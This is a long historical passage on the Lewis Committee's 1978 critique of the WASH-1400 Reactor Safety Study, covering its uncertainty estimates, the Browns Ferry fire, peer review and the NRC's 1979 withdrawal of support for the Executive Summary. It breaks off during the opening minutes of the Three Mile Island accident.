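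Much of the data in WASH-1400 came from other industries. The committee thought this was better than relying on the very limited nuclear record, and called it the best the team could have done. It was less sure that failure rates from ordinary service would hold in the heat and steam of a reactor accident, a question that rested on engineering judgment. It also suggested re-examining the estimates for pipe breaks, which ranged over several powers of ten.

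Human error was particularly hard to quantify. There was little good data on how operators and maintenance workers would behave, so the team relied on expert opinion where data were lacking. No committee member specialized in the subject. The specialists they consulted generally thought the team had done the work well, but the committee could not determine whether this part of the Study was as accurate as the team claimed the whole Study was.

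Extending the analysis from two plants to 100 added uncertainty that the team had not estimated. The committee gave the example of an automatic device that stops a boiling water reactor's recirculation pumps if the reactor fails to scram, which softens the first surge of power. Peach Bottom had the device, and it reduced the calculated probability of a core melt after a failed scram by a factor of 10. Many reactors lacked it in 1975, and some still lacked it in 1978.

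For a reactor like Peach Bottom but without this device, the 10 melts per million reactor-years from failed scrams would become 100, and the total would rise from about 30 to about 120. This one difference in design would therefore raise the total fourfold, nearly as much as an error factor of 5 allows. Some differences between plants would raise the risk and others would lower it, so some would cancel in an average over 100 reactors.

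### Errors that the team did not carry through

The team's method required it to attach an uncertainty to every probability and carry them all through to the final result. The committee found that the team had done so "to an extent". It gave three examples of uncertainties the team had omitted: the one about the control rods, which the square-root model had hidden, and those about some of the ways a containment could fail and about the health effects of radiation.

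Leaving out even a fairly small uncertainty noticeably narrows the final range. Suppose, with invented figures, that the frequency of a core melt has an error factor of 5 and the chance that the containment then bursts has one of 3. If the errors are independent, the error factor for the frequency of a large release is exp(√((ln 5)² + (ln 3)²)), or about 7. An analyst who leaves out the second uncertainty will report 5. If both estimates are likely to be wrong for the same reason, the factor could be as high as 15.

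The same problem affected the estimates of harm. The team's ranges for deaths were supposed to cover uncertainty about the spread of the radioactive cloud, the success of evacuation, the doses people would receive and the effects of those doses, but according to the committee, the team had not separately estimated the uncertainty in most of them. The committee cited exploratory calculations Jan Beyea made for Sweden's energy commission, in which the number of early deaths at a given distance depended strongly on how high the cloud rose and how quickly its contents settled on the ground.

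The committee also objected to "smoothing", the team's transfer of 10 percent of each release category's probability to each of its neighbors. If a category has a probability of 0.5 in a million and its neighbor has 40 in a million, the transfer adds 4 in a million to the smaller category, so nearly all of that category's final probability comes from the adjustment. The committee called the procedure "arbitrary, unnecessary, and plain wrong", although its numerical effect was not large. Smoothing raised the estimate of risk, and the committee remarked that there would have been an outcry if it had lowered the estimate.

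### The mean, the median and a wider band

Critics had also complained that the Study gave medians instead of means. Lewis and colleagues thought this should not have become a major issue, since anyone can calculate the mean of a lognormal curve from its median and width. They faulted the presentation, because the team had not adequately warned readers, and some had mistaken the medians for means.

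This is correct if the width of the error band is right, but the committee had concluded that the band was too narrow. The table shows how much the mean rises as the 90 percent band widens, assuming a lognormal distribution with the Study's median of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years.

| Error factor | 90 percent range, per reactor-year | Mean, per 100,000 reactor-years | Average time between melts with 100 reactors |
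|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 | 8 | 125 years |
| 10 | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 2,000 | 13 | 75 years |
| 30 | 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 670 | 42 | 24 years |

Someone who treated the median as an average would expect a melt about every 200 years. The mean gives an interval of 125 years with the Study's own error factor. With a factor of 30, it gives 24 years, which is less than the working life of a reactor. The mean is the right figure for adding up expected deaths or damage, or for comparing reactors with hazards whose averages come from counting events.

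The mean exaggerates the effect in one respect. With an error factor of 30, much of the mean comes from a small chance that the true rate is very high, in which case there would be several melts. The probability of at least one melt therefore rises more slowly than the mean. For 100 reactors over 20 years, that probability would be about 10 percent if the rate were known to be exactly one in 20,000 per reactor-year. If all the reactors shared the same unknown rate, it would be about 14 percent with an error factor of 5, 17 percent with a factor of 10 and 23 percent with a factor of 30.

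Operating experience could not yet rule out the wide band. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years by 1978. Even at one melt in 670 reactor-years, the top of the widest range in the table, the chance of no melts in that time would have been better than three in five.

### What the committee concluded

The committee wrote that it could not produce a different error factor in the time available, "but we can, and do, feel that 5 is too small". Elsewhere it said it was certain that the error bands were too narrow but could not say by how much. It attributed the narrow bands to inadequate data, poor statistical treatment, the inability to quantify common-cause failures, and the study team's inconsistent handling of uncertainties through the calculation.

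The committee could not say whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, because it saw no way to weigh the Study's flaws against each other. The estimate could be too high because the Study gave too little credit to people's ability to adapt during an accident, and because regulators' cautious habits had influenced the choice of uncertain values throughout. It could be too low because the Study treated common-cause failures inadequately, and there were "nagging issues" about accidents that it might have missed.

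The Lewis Committee could be certain that the error bands were too narrow without having an opinion on whether the central estimate was too high or too low. Errors in the central value can go either way, and several of them may cancel, but leaving out a source of uncertainty nearly always narrows the band, so such omissions add up. Anyone who accepts that the team left out the differences between plants and the disagreement over the control rods can conclude that the range was too small without knowing the true frequency of core melts.

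The conclusion's weakness is that it gave regulators no new error factor to use in their calculations. "Too small" could mean that the factor should be 7 or 70, and as the table shows, the choice greatly changes the expected number of accidents. The committee did better with delayed cancers, where it could ask radiation experts how far they disagreed and suggest a wider limit. It had nothing comparable for core melts, and producing a new band would have meant redoing much of the Study.

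The committee still recommended wider use of the method. It thought analysts could calculate probabilities where they had adequate data or enough expertise to supply credible judgments, and that even bounds would be useful if they stated the results properly. But von Hippel doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to be highly confident that the probability of a core melt was far below the limit set by experience.

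### The utilities' reply

EPRI published its own reviews of the draft in 1975 and compared them with the committee's report in 1979. It claimed that the Study could not have significantly understated the risk and had probably overstated it considerably. Its most likely estimate was that the mean was too high by a factor of 12 and the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. It estimated that any understatement of the risk would be by a factor of less than 4.

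The two reviews agreed on most other matters. Erdmann and Kelly (1979), in *Probabilistic Safety Analysis V*, list the square-root model, smoothing, common-cause failures and the difficulty of following the Study's calculations among the points of agreement. EPRI's program manager wrote in the same volume that Lewis had "found little that had not already been said". The reviews disagreed mainly on whether the Study's numbers were pessimistic and on failures to scram.

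The factors of 12 and 13 came from a list of 27 items that EPRI's reviewers had thought inadequately treated in the draft. They judged how much each would change the median or widen the uncertainty, and in 1979 EPRI's contractor combined the judgments that still applied to the final Study. Three of them lowered the median probability:

2 (learning from experience) × 3 (operators' behavior) × 2 (location of pipe breaks, and steam explosions) = 12.

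The reviewers widened the error band by allowing a factor of 3 for extrapolating from two plants to 100 and a factor of 10 for inconsistencies in the analysis. If the errors are independent, these two factors combine to about 13, and including the Study's original factor of 5 brings the total to about 20.

EPRI was saying that the error factor should have been about 20, not 65 (5 × 13). A factor of 20 makes the range from top to bottom 400-fold instead of 25-fold. The industry therefore agreed with the committee on the point the committee cared about most, and estimated how much wider the range should be.

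The claim that the Study was pessimistic is weaker. EPRI's summary of the report applies the factor of 12 to the mean, while Erdmann and Kelly apply it to the median, and the two give different results when the band is wider. The table shows both results, again for lognormal curves.

| Assumption | Median, per million reactor-years | Error factor | Mean, per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
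| The Study | 50 | 5 | 80 |
| The Study's median with EPRI's wider band | 50 | 20 | 260 |
| EPRI's median and band | 4 | 20 | 22 |
| The same, without the factor of 3 for operators | 12.5 | 20 | 66 |

EPRI's two changes together lower the mean by a factor of a little under 4. They lower the median by a factor of 12, but the wider band alone would triple the mean. The argument therefore depends on the three downward adjustments to the median, particularly the one for operators. If operators do as much harm in some accidents as they do good in others, that factor should be 1, and the mean is only slightly below the Study's.

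The reviewers had assumed that, since many accidents would take hours to affect the public, knowledgeable people at the plant could limit the damage or shut the reactor down safely. The committee also thought it quite likely that the Study had underrated operators' ability to do this. But it suspected that the team might have overlooked some accidents in which human error had serious consequences, and it saw no easy way to weigh the help operators could give against the harm they could do. EPRI's factor of 3 reflects only the help. The factor of 2 for learning is also doubtful as a correction. It presumably reflects reactors getting safer with experience, so a core-melt estimate for Surry and Peach Bottom as they were in 1975 could be right without it.

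EPRI's least convincing figure is its limit of a factor of 4 on how optimistic the Study could have been. Erdmann and Kelly explain that it came from inferring the probability of a core melt for the rest of the century from the dates when reactors were expected to start operating, and they call the conclusion tentative. The operating record could not have supported it. Even if the true rate had been one melt in 1,000 reactor-years, 20 times the Study's median, there was still about an even chance of seeing none in 659 reactor-years.

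EPRI's reviewers were not independent of the Study either. They worked for a contractor, Science Applications, Inc., and most of the staff who began the project in 1974 had worked on the Study. The utilities also had an interest in a low estimate. But the reviewers who knew the Study well were in a good position to find its errors. They also listed their adjustments one by one, so a reader who disagrees with one can remove it and recalculate, which the committee's verdict does not allow.

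The disagreement about scrams suggests how wide the error bands needed to be. Erdmann and Kelly report that a new analysis of the fault tree for a pressurized water reactor, using more recent component data, found a failure to scram about ten times less likely than the Study had estimated, which implies a probability of about 4 in a million per attempt. The calculation that the committee preferred, based on the German relays, gave 6 in 100,000 for water-cooled reactors in general, about 15 times as high. Part of the difference may be real, because designs vary, and part probably comes from the method, since component records may not reveal a defect that disables every relay at once. Both groups had the Study and several more years of experience to draw on.

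## What the Lewis Committee said about overlooked accidents, peer review and the summary

An error band covers only the accidents that analysts included in their calculation. If they missed an important one, the true risk can lie outside the band, even if they calculated it carefully. The Lewis Committee therefore considered separately whether the study had left out important accidents. It also reviewed fires, earthquakes, human error and sabotage, and examined how Rasmussen's team had handled peer review and summarized the study for readers.

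### How complete an analysis needs to be

Every analysis of this kind is incomplete, because nobody can list all the ways a plant might fail. Lewis and colleagues thought this point true but superficial. They asked instead whether the study team had missed anything significant, meaning anything that would at least double the overall risk. For core melts, the missed accidents would need a combined frequency of at least one per 20,000 reactor-years. The team could have overlooked a dozen accidents as frequent as Surry's large pipe breaks without exceeding that frequency.

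Analysts can miss an accident sequence because they lack the engineering insight to think of it, or because they drop it too soon as improbable. The committee had no reason to doubt the team's claim that the dropped sequences added up to very little, but had not checked it. Some critics argued that failures in a reactor could combine in ways that event trees cannot represent. The committee thought the method could handle such combinations, because the Study had found several, and a sequence that crosses several trees looks like any other once drawn. The question was whether the analysts had the insight to find all the sequences that mattered.

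The members disagreed about how much overlooked accidents could add to the risk. Since 1975, analysts had recalculated several accident sequences, but no new one had turned up that would double or triple the estimated risk. Several hundred reactor-years of operation had also passed, so the early stages of any unforeseen accident might have begun to appear. The committee knew of no such case, except possibly the Browns Ferry fire. Some members concluded that missed accidents could multiply the risk by a small factor at most, not by ten. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up.

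This argument is stronger against a tenfold error than a twofold one, as a rough calculation shows. If an unknown type of accident caused one melt in 2,000 reactor-years, ten times the Study's total, and its early stages led to a melt one time in 100, those early stages would occur once in 20 reactor-years. That is about 15 times in the 300 reactor-years that the largest reactors had run, and engineers would probably have noticed. If the unknown accident only doubled the Study's total, its early stages would have occurred once or twice, and engineers could easily have missed their importance. The argument does not apply to an accident without early stages, such as the sudden bursting of a reactor vessel.

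In a footnote to this argument, von Hippel repeated his doubt that the method could show with high confidence that the melt rate was well below the limit set by experience. That limit was roughly one melt in 300 reactor-years. The Study's estimate was lower by a factor of nearly 70, and only the calculation supported the difference. He questioned how much confidence a calculation can justify when nobody can count the accidents it leaves out, an objection that applies even if the true rate is low.

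### The fire at Browns Ferry

The Browns Ferry fire started shortly after noon on March 22, 1975, at an opening where electrical cables passed through a wall into the reactor building. According to CCNR, an antinuclear group that quotes the NRC's report on the fire, air flowing through the opening carried away the contents of the extinguishers, and the flames kept coming back. About 15 minutes passed before anyone raised the alarm. The plant's emergency procedure listed two telephone numbers for reporting a fire, and confusion over which was correct added to the delay.

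The committee called this fire the most serious accident at a commercial water-cooled reactor in the United States up to that time. It disabled various safety systems that should have been independent of one another. To keep the core covered, the operators had to replace the water that was boiling away, and most ways of doing so required low pressure in the reactor. They controlled the pressure with eleven relief valves. Seven failed early in the fire and the other four after five and a half hours. The only remaining source of water was a pump intended for the control rods, which was too small to keep up for long. Workers repaired the valves in time, and the reactor shut down safely.

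For the final Study, Rasmussen's team assumed that such a fire had started and assigned probabilities to the ways in which events might have gone differently. The result was a chance of about one in 300 that the fire would have led to a melt. The team's estimate of 10 melts per million reactor-years from fires therefore implies about one such fire every 330 reactor-years:

1/330 per reactor-year × 1/300 ≈ 0.00001 per reactor-year.

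Lewis and colleagues objected to the way the team had treated the last four valves. Their failure would have been more dangerous earlier in the fire, when the reactor was boiling off water faster, so the team needed the probability that they would fail sooner. It had one observation, the five and a half hours. It assumed that the valves failed at random, at a constant rate, with that time as the average. The probability of failure within t hours is then:

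P = 1 − exp(−t/5.5).

At t = 5.5 this gives 63 percent, so the model implied that the valves would usually have failed sooner than they did.

The valves failed because they ran out of compressed air. They drew it from a shared tank, which the operators had emptied by opening the valves repeatedly to keep the pressure down. The time of failure depended on how much air the tank held and how quickly the operators used it. The committee pointed out that the same formula would give a car that has gone 250 miles on a full tank of gas about a 15 percent chance of going 500 miles on the next tank.

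For similar reasons, the committee disliked the argument over whether the Browns Ferry fire had been a near miss. A meteorite that lands within a hundred yards of someone is a near miss because chance decides where it falls, but a car that passes five feet away on a two-way street is not, because its driver is steering. To call the fire a near miss, an analyst would have to identify steps that chance could have changed, and the committee found few. It declined to say whether one in 300 was a better estimate than those of other analysts.

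If the disputed chance of a melt had been one in 60, fires would have contributed about 50 melts per million reactor-years. That would have doubled the Study's estimate, which was the committee's own test of significance. The committee gave no figure, but it was not convinced that fires contributed little to the risk.

The committee was more interested in what the fire revealed about the plant. Browns Ferry had violated safety rules that required the cables of duplicate systems to run separately, so that a fire in one cable tray could not disable both. The committee wanted an impartial body to use the fire to help quantify such lapses, human behavior and common-cause failures. It thought people had spent too much effort on assigning blame and arguing about the near miss. *Safety Deficiencies at Browns Ferry Nuclear*, a factsheet by NIRS, another antinuclear group, says the fire led to the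 federal fire code meant to ensure that no single fire can prevent operators from shutting down a reactor safely.

### Design defects and common causes

A fault tree describes a plant as the analyst believes it to be. If the builders departed from the design, or the design was wrong, even a tree with perfect logic can give the wrong answer. The committee cited the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which twisted apart in a fairly light wind because of the way air flowed around it. It also cited the DC-10 airliner, in which a baggage door's failure buckled a partition that carried the hydraulic lines.

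The committee gave similar examples from reactors. Inspectors had recently found that some safety pumps at Surry had less water pressure at their inlets than the manufacturer specified. At some plants, electrical equipment inside the containment could not withstand the heat and steam of a loss-of-coolant accident. The committee did not know how much such defects added to the probability of a core melt, but considered them unavoidable in any large, complex system.

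Defects of this kind are one source of common-cause failures. The Study's defenders had argued that inventing new common causes was pointless, because a common cause could lead to a melt only through a sequence that already ended in one. Lewis and colleagues agreed with the premise, but noted that the team had analyzed only the sequences that looked reasonably probable in a normal analysis. A common cause could make a discarded sequence much more probable. In an example with invented figures, an accident starts once in ten years and leads to a melt if three safety systems fail, each of which fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the melt frequency is one in 10 million reactor-years, and an analyst would probably drop the sequence. If a single defect disables all three systems one time in 10,000, the frequency is about one in 100,000, as high as the team's estimate for fires.

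The committee also explained why independent failures are easier to manage, but made an arithmetic error. It imagined an accident that requires three failures, each with a probability of one in 100, and wrote that the first two would occur some 10,000 times before the accident had even a 1 percent chance of happening. But 10,000 is the number of trials needed to reach that chance. In those trials, each failure would occur about 100 times, and the first two would coincide only about once. Engineers could therefore measure the single failures well, but would have much less warning of the accident than the committee suggested.

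The committee was not convinced that the Study had covered common causes completely, so it recommended defending plants against the events that start them: fires, earthquakes, acts of violence, explosions, massive electrical failures, human error, floods and storms. If plants could withstand these, and analysts could put limits on the remaining risk, much of the theoretical dispute would no longer matter. This is sensible advice for external hazards, but it would do less against defects like the one that disabled the West German scram relays, because nobody can prepare for a particular manufacturing fault before knowing about it.

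### Earthquakes, sabotage and war

An earthquake shakes the whole plant at once, so it is an obvious common cause of failures. The team put the chance that an earthquake would disable two safety systems and cause a core melt at 3 in 100,000. The committee found two errors in this figure. The team had ignored the number of possible pairs of systems, and it had used the same square-root method as in the disputed control-rod calculation.

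Correcting these errors would probably not have changed the conclusion. Ten systems, for example, form 45 pairs. If failures were independent, each pair would have a one-in-a-million chance of failing, so the chance of losing at least two systems would be about 4.5 in 100,000, close to the team's figure. If an earthquake that disabled one system always disabled them all, that chance would be one in 1,000, about 33 times the team's figure. The estimate would then rise from 0.1 to about 3 melts per million reactor-years, only 6 percent of the Study's total.

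The more important assumption was that an earthquake had only a one-in-1,000 chance of disabling any given system. In a 1976 study, T. Hsieh and David Okrent of the University of California, Los Angeles, allowed for mistakes in design and construction and concluded that earthquakes might contribute significantly to the risk. The committee said such mistakes could greatly reduce a plant's supposed safety margins. It did not choose between the two calculations, because nobody had yet done an analysis good enough to settle the question, but it said such an analysis must be done.

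The committee agreed with leaving sabotage out of the calculation, since nobody could estimate its probability with any confidence. It considered sabotage an important issue, but thought saboteurs could force an expensive shutdown much more easily than they could cause a melt. It did not answer the Union of Concerned Scientists' point that saboteurs could choose the weather and the location. Leaving out a risk that nobody can estimate is reasonable, but the total then covers only accidents, and anyone comparing it with other hazards should make this clear. The committee also warned that conventional war could damage reactors and add substantially to the risk in much of the world, and it suggested different reactor designs and sites for those regions.

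### Operators as a danger and as a defense

People can start an accident, make one worse, or mistakenly leave safety equipment disabled after maintenance, but they can also save the plant. The committee considered human behavior central to the Study's results and was surprised that so few reviewers had commented on it.

Event trees represent some of these roles better than others. A valve that a maintenance worker left closed is much like a broken valve, so it fits easily into a fault tree. An operator who has only a few minutes to act is harder to represent, because the trees do not easily account for time. Improvisation is harder still, because analysts cannot list in advance everything a resourceful crew might try.

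At Browns Ferry, human error started the fire, and the staff made further mistakes, such as waiting too long to use water on it. They also improvised under great pressure, and the committee credited them with saving the reactor. WASH-1400 had given almost no credit for such rescues, except in its analysis of that fire.

The committee would not weigh the accidents that operators might prevent against the harm they might do, but there is some reason to worry more about the harm. Skilled operators can at most prevent accidents that are already in the calculation, so if they stopped two-thirds of them, the risk would fall by a factor of three. A mistake can turn a minor event into an accident that the analysts never considered, and there is no similar limit on how much risk that could add. Lewis and colleagues recommended that the NRC systematically assess what better data on human performance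 it needed. They also complained that the NRC had not given enough priority to the Study's findings on transients, small leaks and human error.

### A report that reviewers could not check

The committee considered peer review the only known way to control the quality of technical work, and found the review of the Study inadequate. One reason was that the report was so hard to follow that outsiders could not confirm its calculations. It was nearly a foot thick, its pages were not numbered consecutively, and it had no index. Members who tried to follow a calculation went from the main report to one appendix and then another without reaching a final answer. Some thirty pages on common-cause failures appeared word for word in two places, and another appendix referred readers to both without mentioning that the text was the same.

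Reviewers had little time between the draft and the final version to check so large a report. Many of the people qualified to check it worked for the reactor industry, and the committee assumed that some of them would hesitate to criticize. Useful comments were lost among many others, because "peer comment" in this field had come to mean anything anybody sent in. The Summary and two chapters of the main report compared nuclear risks with others in a way that suggested the nuclear risks were acceptable. This drew reviewers into arguing about nuclear power when few people were available to check the mathematics.

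The study team grouped similar review comments and answered them together. The committee accepted this approach as valid but found that the team had ignored or evaded some cogent criticisms. Reviewers had repeatedly asked the team to label charts "early fatalities" instead of "fatalities" and to show where experience ended and extrapolation began on the comparison curves, but the team made neither change.

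Two of the study team's technical answers were also weak. To defend fault trees, the team had published 50 comparisons in which the observed failure rate was within a factor of 4 of the prediction. The committee noted that the successful predictions were for simple equipment such as meters and switches, in which a single component with a known failure rate determined the result. These comparisons tested the failure data but did little to test whether a fault tree could combine many failures correctly.

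The other answer concerned radioactive strontium leaking into groundwater after a melt. The team had written that in a fairly small river, with a flow of 13,000 cubic feet per second, the concentration would be well below the legal limit. Elsewhere the Study gave a leak of more than 100 curies a day. Such a river carries about 32 billion liters a day, so:

100 curies ÷ 32 billion liters ≈ 3 billionths of a curie per liter.

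The limit for drinking water was 0.3 billionths. By the Study's own figures, the contamination would have been ten times the limit.

A company reviewer told the committee that 34 of the 45 deficiencies he had found in the draft remained in the final version. His breakdown is hard to reconcile with the figure of 34, since it lists 18 deficiencies that the team had adequately addressed, which would leave 27. The committee quoted him without endorsing his count.

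Lewis and colleagues wrote that part of the NRC staff had become defensive and, at worst, had developed a "siege mentality". They had some sympathy, because the staff faced both rational and irrational attacks, but thought the NRC would benefit from telling them apart. For future studies, they recommended separating technical review and social commentary from the beginning, allowing enough time, and giving responsible reviewers access to the supporting documents.

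Daniel Ford, director of the Union of Concerned Scientists, made the more serious charge that the team had deliberately avoided evidence about quality assurance, the system of inspections meant to ensure that plants are built and run as designed. He relied on two memoranda by a team member, E. Gilbert, which described an Approach A, collecting only evidence that supported confidence in the inspections, and an Approach B, examining the defects that government audits had found.

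Gilbert preferred B. The committee dismissed the charge of dishonesty because A was rejected, but it strongly disapproved of the team's having considered A. Von Hippel dissociated himself from this part of the report. The committee's conclusion seems slightly too lenient, because Gilbert had described the aim of B as finding that the audits had caught all major defects and that they had been corrected, so B also started from its conclusion. The final Study also omitted a section on quality assurance. The team said the section was not relevant to the task, and Gilbert defended the omission partly on the grounds that opponents of nuclear power could have misused the facts in it.

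### The verdict on the Executive Summary

The committee called the Summary a poor description of the report and thought the NRC should not present it as one. The Summary addressed the public in a "generally soothing tone", did not show the full consequences of an accident, and did not sufficiently emphasize how uncertain the probabilities were. The committee concluded that the Summary had lent itself to misuse, and that people had misused the Study to judge whether reactor risks were acceptable. According to Hendrie, Lewis told the commissioners that the Summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, and should not have been attached to the report.

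Lewis and colleagues thought it would have been more proper for the NRC to publish the comparisons in a separate document. This would have made clear that the comparisons were an interpretation, but it would not have corrected them, because readers would still have needed to know about the delayed deaths and the wider uncertainty.

The committee also explained that such comparisons cannot settle whether a risk is acceptable, because people respond to more than the size of a probability. It quoted the economist John Maynard Keynes on the naturalist Buffon, who had argued that a probability of one in 10,000 is negligible because a healthy man of 56 ignores a similar chance of dying within the day. Keynes replied with the historian Edward Gibbon's example of a public lottery about to choose one victim from 10,000 ticket holders, few of whom would feel at ease. The committee added that people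 would also have to consider the economics of nuclear power, its environmental effects and the spread of nuclear weapons.

### What the method was good for

Despite its criticisms, the committee called the Study a conscientious and honest effort and a substantial advance on earlier attempts to estimate reactor risks. Although flawed, the Study provided the most complete single picture of accident probabilities available. It was also the first to calculate delayed cancers, genetic damage and contaminated land systematically.

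The Study had already brought some practical benefits. Operators had dealt with the check-valve problem in the affected reactors. The committee called this problem the main contributor to core melts in pressurized water reactors, though in the Study's figures it was the main contributor only to the worst releases. NRC staff were using similar methods to study backup power systems, the siting of plants near airports and the containers that carry spent fuel. The Study had also called into question the rules for choosing reactor sites, which rested partly on the view that any meltdown would be catastrophic.

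Lewis and colleagues wanted the NRC to adopt the method faster, but to match the kind of answer to the evidence:

| What analysts have | What the committee recommended |
|---|---|
| Adequate data and uncertainties they can quantify | Give an absolute probability for the system |
| Data that support only upper or lower limits | Give the limits and qualify them properly |
| Too little data for either | Map the accident sequences and state the limits of knowledge |
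| The Study's figures for overall risk | Do not use them uncritically in regulation or public policy |

The committee did not want analysts pressured to quantify what they could not. It also distinguished the Study's aim of making a realistic estimate from a regulator's task, which requires the usual safety margins. It thought the model of harm outside the plant needed substantial improvement before the NRC used it in regulation.

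The committee trusted the method most for ranking accidents. It recommended using the rankings to set priorities for research, inspection and enforcement, and using the method to test existing rules and evaluate new designs. Rankings are more reliable than absolute figures because some errors affect every accident alike. If all the failure rates for pumps are too low by a factor of 3, the estimated frequency of a core melt will be wrong, but accidents that depend equally on pumps will stay in the same order.

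Errors that affect only some accidents can still distort a ranking. The Study concluded that transients dominated the risk in boiling water reactors but not in pressurized water reactors. The committee noted that this conclusion depended heavily on the Study's estimates of how often scrams fail, which were among the numbers the committee trusted least. A ranking also gives no information about an accident that analysts have left out, as Rasmussen's team had left out electrical fires before Browns Ferry.

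## The withdrawn summary and the accident at Three Mile Island, 1979

The NRC took four months to decide how to act on the Lewis Committee's advice, partly because its staff could not agree on what the committee had meant. On January 18, 1979, the commissioners withdrew their endorsement of the Executive Summary and declared the Study's estimate of overall risk unreliable. Ten weeks later, much of the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, melted in an accident that combined the kinds of failure the Study had ranked highest.

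### The staff's draft

At a public meeting on December 14, 1978, a staff member named Bunch presented a draft response to the commissioners. He told them that the staff's opinions of the committee's report varied about as much as their opinions of the Study, and that people seemed to have read their existing views into it (NRC 1978). The main disagreement was over whether anyone could still use the Study's numbers. Commissioner John Ahearne had understood Lewis to mean that the uncertainty was too great even for comparing one accident with another. Some of the staff thought that nobody should use any figure without checking it independently. The committee's report does not support such a strict reading, since it recommended using the rankings to set priorities.

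The draft accepted the committee's findings and conceded that people had misused the Study, but it did not prohibit using the numerical estimates. It also did not list the NRC's past statements about the Study, because the staff preferred to set a course for the future. Some of those statements were embarrassing. One NRC letter had called the summary a "fair and accurate" explanation of the full Study in layman's terms, and Bunch admitted that the contrast with the committee's verdict could not be greater.

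The Union of Concerned Scientists wanted the NRC to call the Study a "discredited document". It argued that the NRC's judgment that reactors were safe depended on the Study, so the NRC would have to reopen that judgment by writing new rules. Most of the NRC staff rejected the label. The argument was only partly right. The NRC licensed plants under engineering rules older than the Study, but the AEC had cited the Study in its environmental impact statements when addressing the probability of the worst accidents.

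### What the NRC withdrew and what it kept

The commissioners went further than the draft Bunch had described. In the policy statement Hendrie sent to three congressional chairmen, they withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the Executive Summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. They adopted the committee's recommendation that nobody use the Study's absolute risk figures uncritically in regulation or public policy. They also said, more bluntly than the committee had, that the NRC "does not regard as reliable" the Study's numerical estimate of the overall risk.

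The statement and the instructions to the staff treated the parts of the Study differently:

| Part of the Study | The NRC's decision |
|---|---|
| Executive Summary | Endorsement withdrawn |
| Estimate of overall risk | Not reliable; comparisons with other risks must show the wide uncertainty |
| Probabilities of particular events | Not the principal basis for any regulatory decision, but usable for comparing designs |
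| Model of harm outside the plant | Not a basis for licensing individual sites until analysts had refined and tested it |
| Event trees and fault trees | Wider use in regulation, where the data were adequate |

The staff had to send the committee's report to everyone known to have received the Study, and from then on could distribute the summary only with that report attached. They also had to find out how far past licensing decisions had relied on the Study and, by June 30, write detailed procedures for using risk assessment.

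One instruction to the whole NRC staff came from a doubt that only von Hippel had recorded, in a footnote to the committee's report. Anyone who compared reactor risks with other risks had to mention how difficult it was to have high confidence in estimates "well below the values set by experience".

In the statement, the commissioners accepted that the Study was a substantial advance, told the staff to use its component parts where the data allowed, and supported "the extended use" of probabilistic risk assessment. People often describe the statement as a repudiation of the whole Study, which is wrong. But the commissioners disowned more than the 12-page summary. The NRC also no longer stood behind the Study's estimate of overall risk, the result that officials and industry had quoted most.

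### How the press and Congress took it

According to *Friday January 19, 1979* (1979), an online digest of that day's news, the New York Times reported that the NRC had withdrawn "most of its support" for the Study. The next week, the Science News headline *Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC* (1979) used "discredited," the word that the Union of Concerned Scientists had asked for and most of the staff had rejected. A magazine article that March had a more accurate title, *NRC withdraws rassmussen summary endorsement* (1979). It listed Rasmussen himself, for an article he wrote in fall 1978, among those who had quoted the summary to show that reactors were extremely safe.

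Supporters of nuclear power thought the NRC had been unfair. Gerald Day, executive director of the Illinois Commission on Atomic Energy, wrote to Hendrie that the NRC's press release and the resulting coverage were far more negative than the Lewis report. He had a point about the coverage. His main evidence against the NRC was a sentence listing the committee's criticisms, but he left out its opening, which in the policy statement praises the Study's method. The NRC replied that a careful reading showed the release was consistent with the report. When another letter listed misconceptions that the statement had created, the NRC answered that it had supplemented the statement in testimony to Congress.

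Four people debated the decision on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report on January 23. John Taylor, who ran Westinghouse's reactor division, said that the NRC had not withdrawn its endorsement and would use the techniques more effectively. Henry Kendall, a physicist and co-founder of the Union of Concerned Scientists, said that the NRC had repudiated the Study's central findings and that the industry's claim of proven safety was now "demolished". Kendall was closer to the truth about the numbers, and Taylor about the method. But Kendall went too far in treating the decision as grounds for reviewing every operating reactor and shutting some down, which Lewis said his report did not justify.

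Lewis said that the study team had "overstepped the state of the art" by giving results more precise than its data and statistics could support. Asked whether nuclear power was less safe than people had thought, he said no, but "we're not as clear about the safety of nuclear power as we were". He applauded the NRC for giving up a technically indefensible position. He also wanted it to have minor reactor incidents investigated as thoroughly as aircraft accidents, because theory alone would not reveal everything. He preferred that an outside body do this, so that the regulator was not reviewing itself.

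Udall was pleased that the NRC was starting to act as an impartial referee, but he warned against overstating the news, because reactors might prove either safer or less safe than the Study had estimated. His subcommittee held a hearing on February 26, published as *Reactor safety study review* (House Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs, 1979). In *Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie* (1979), Hendrie told the members that licensed commercial plants had run for about 440 reactor-years without an accident that significantly affected public health and safety, and he offered this record as support for the NRC's approach. The support was fairly weak, because even if such accidents happened once in 150 reactor-years on average, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 440.

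The decision discouraged NRC staff from using the method the commissioners had just endorsed. Tom Murley, who had helped Rasmussen at the AEC, later told the NRC's historian that it "had a chilling effect on the staff".

### The accident of March 28

The second reactor at Three Mile Island had been in commercial service for three months. At about four in the morning on March 28, while it was running at nearly full power, the pumps that fed water to its steam generators stopped. In a pressurized water reactor, the steam generators pass heat from the core to the circuit that drives the turbine, so the reactor had lost its normal way of removing heat. Backup feedwater pumps started as designed, but someone had left the valves between them and the steam generators closed. The operators noticed and opened the valves after about eight minutes.

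The reactor's water meanwhile heated up and its pressure rose. Within seconds, a relief valve opened to let off steam, and the reactor shut itself down. The pressure fell and the valve should have closed, but it stuck open. A light on the operators' panel went out when the valve received the electrical signal to close, and they took this to mean that it had closed. Water was now escaping through the valve about as fast as it would from a small broken pipe.

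After about two minutes, the falling pressure automatically started the high-pressure emergency cooling pumps. These would probably have kept the core covered if the operators had left them alone. But the operators were watching the water level in the pressurizer, the tank that sits below the relief valve and controls the system's pressure. The level was rising because steam was forming elsewhere in the system and pushing water into the tank. The operators were trained never to let the tank fill, and a high level seemed to mean that the reactor had plenty of water. Less than five minutes into the accident, they shut off one emergency pump and cut back the flow from the others.

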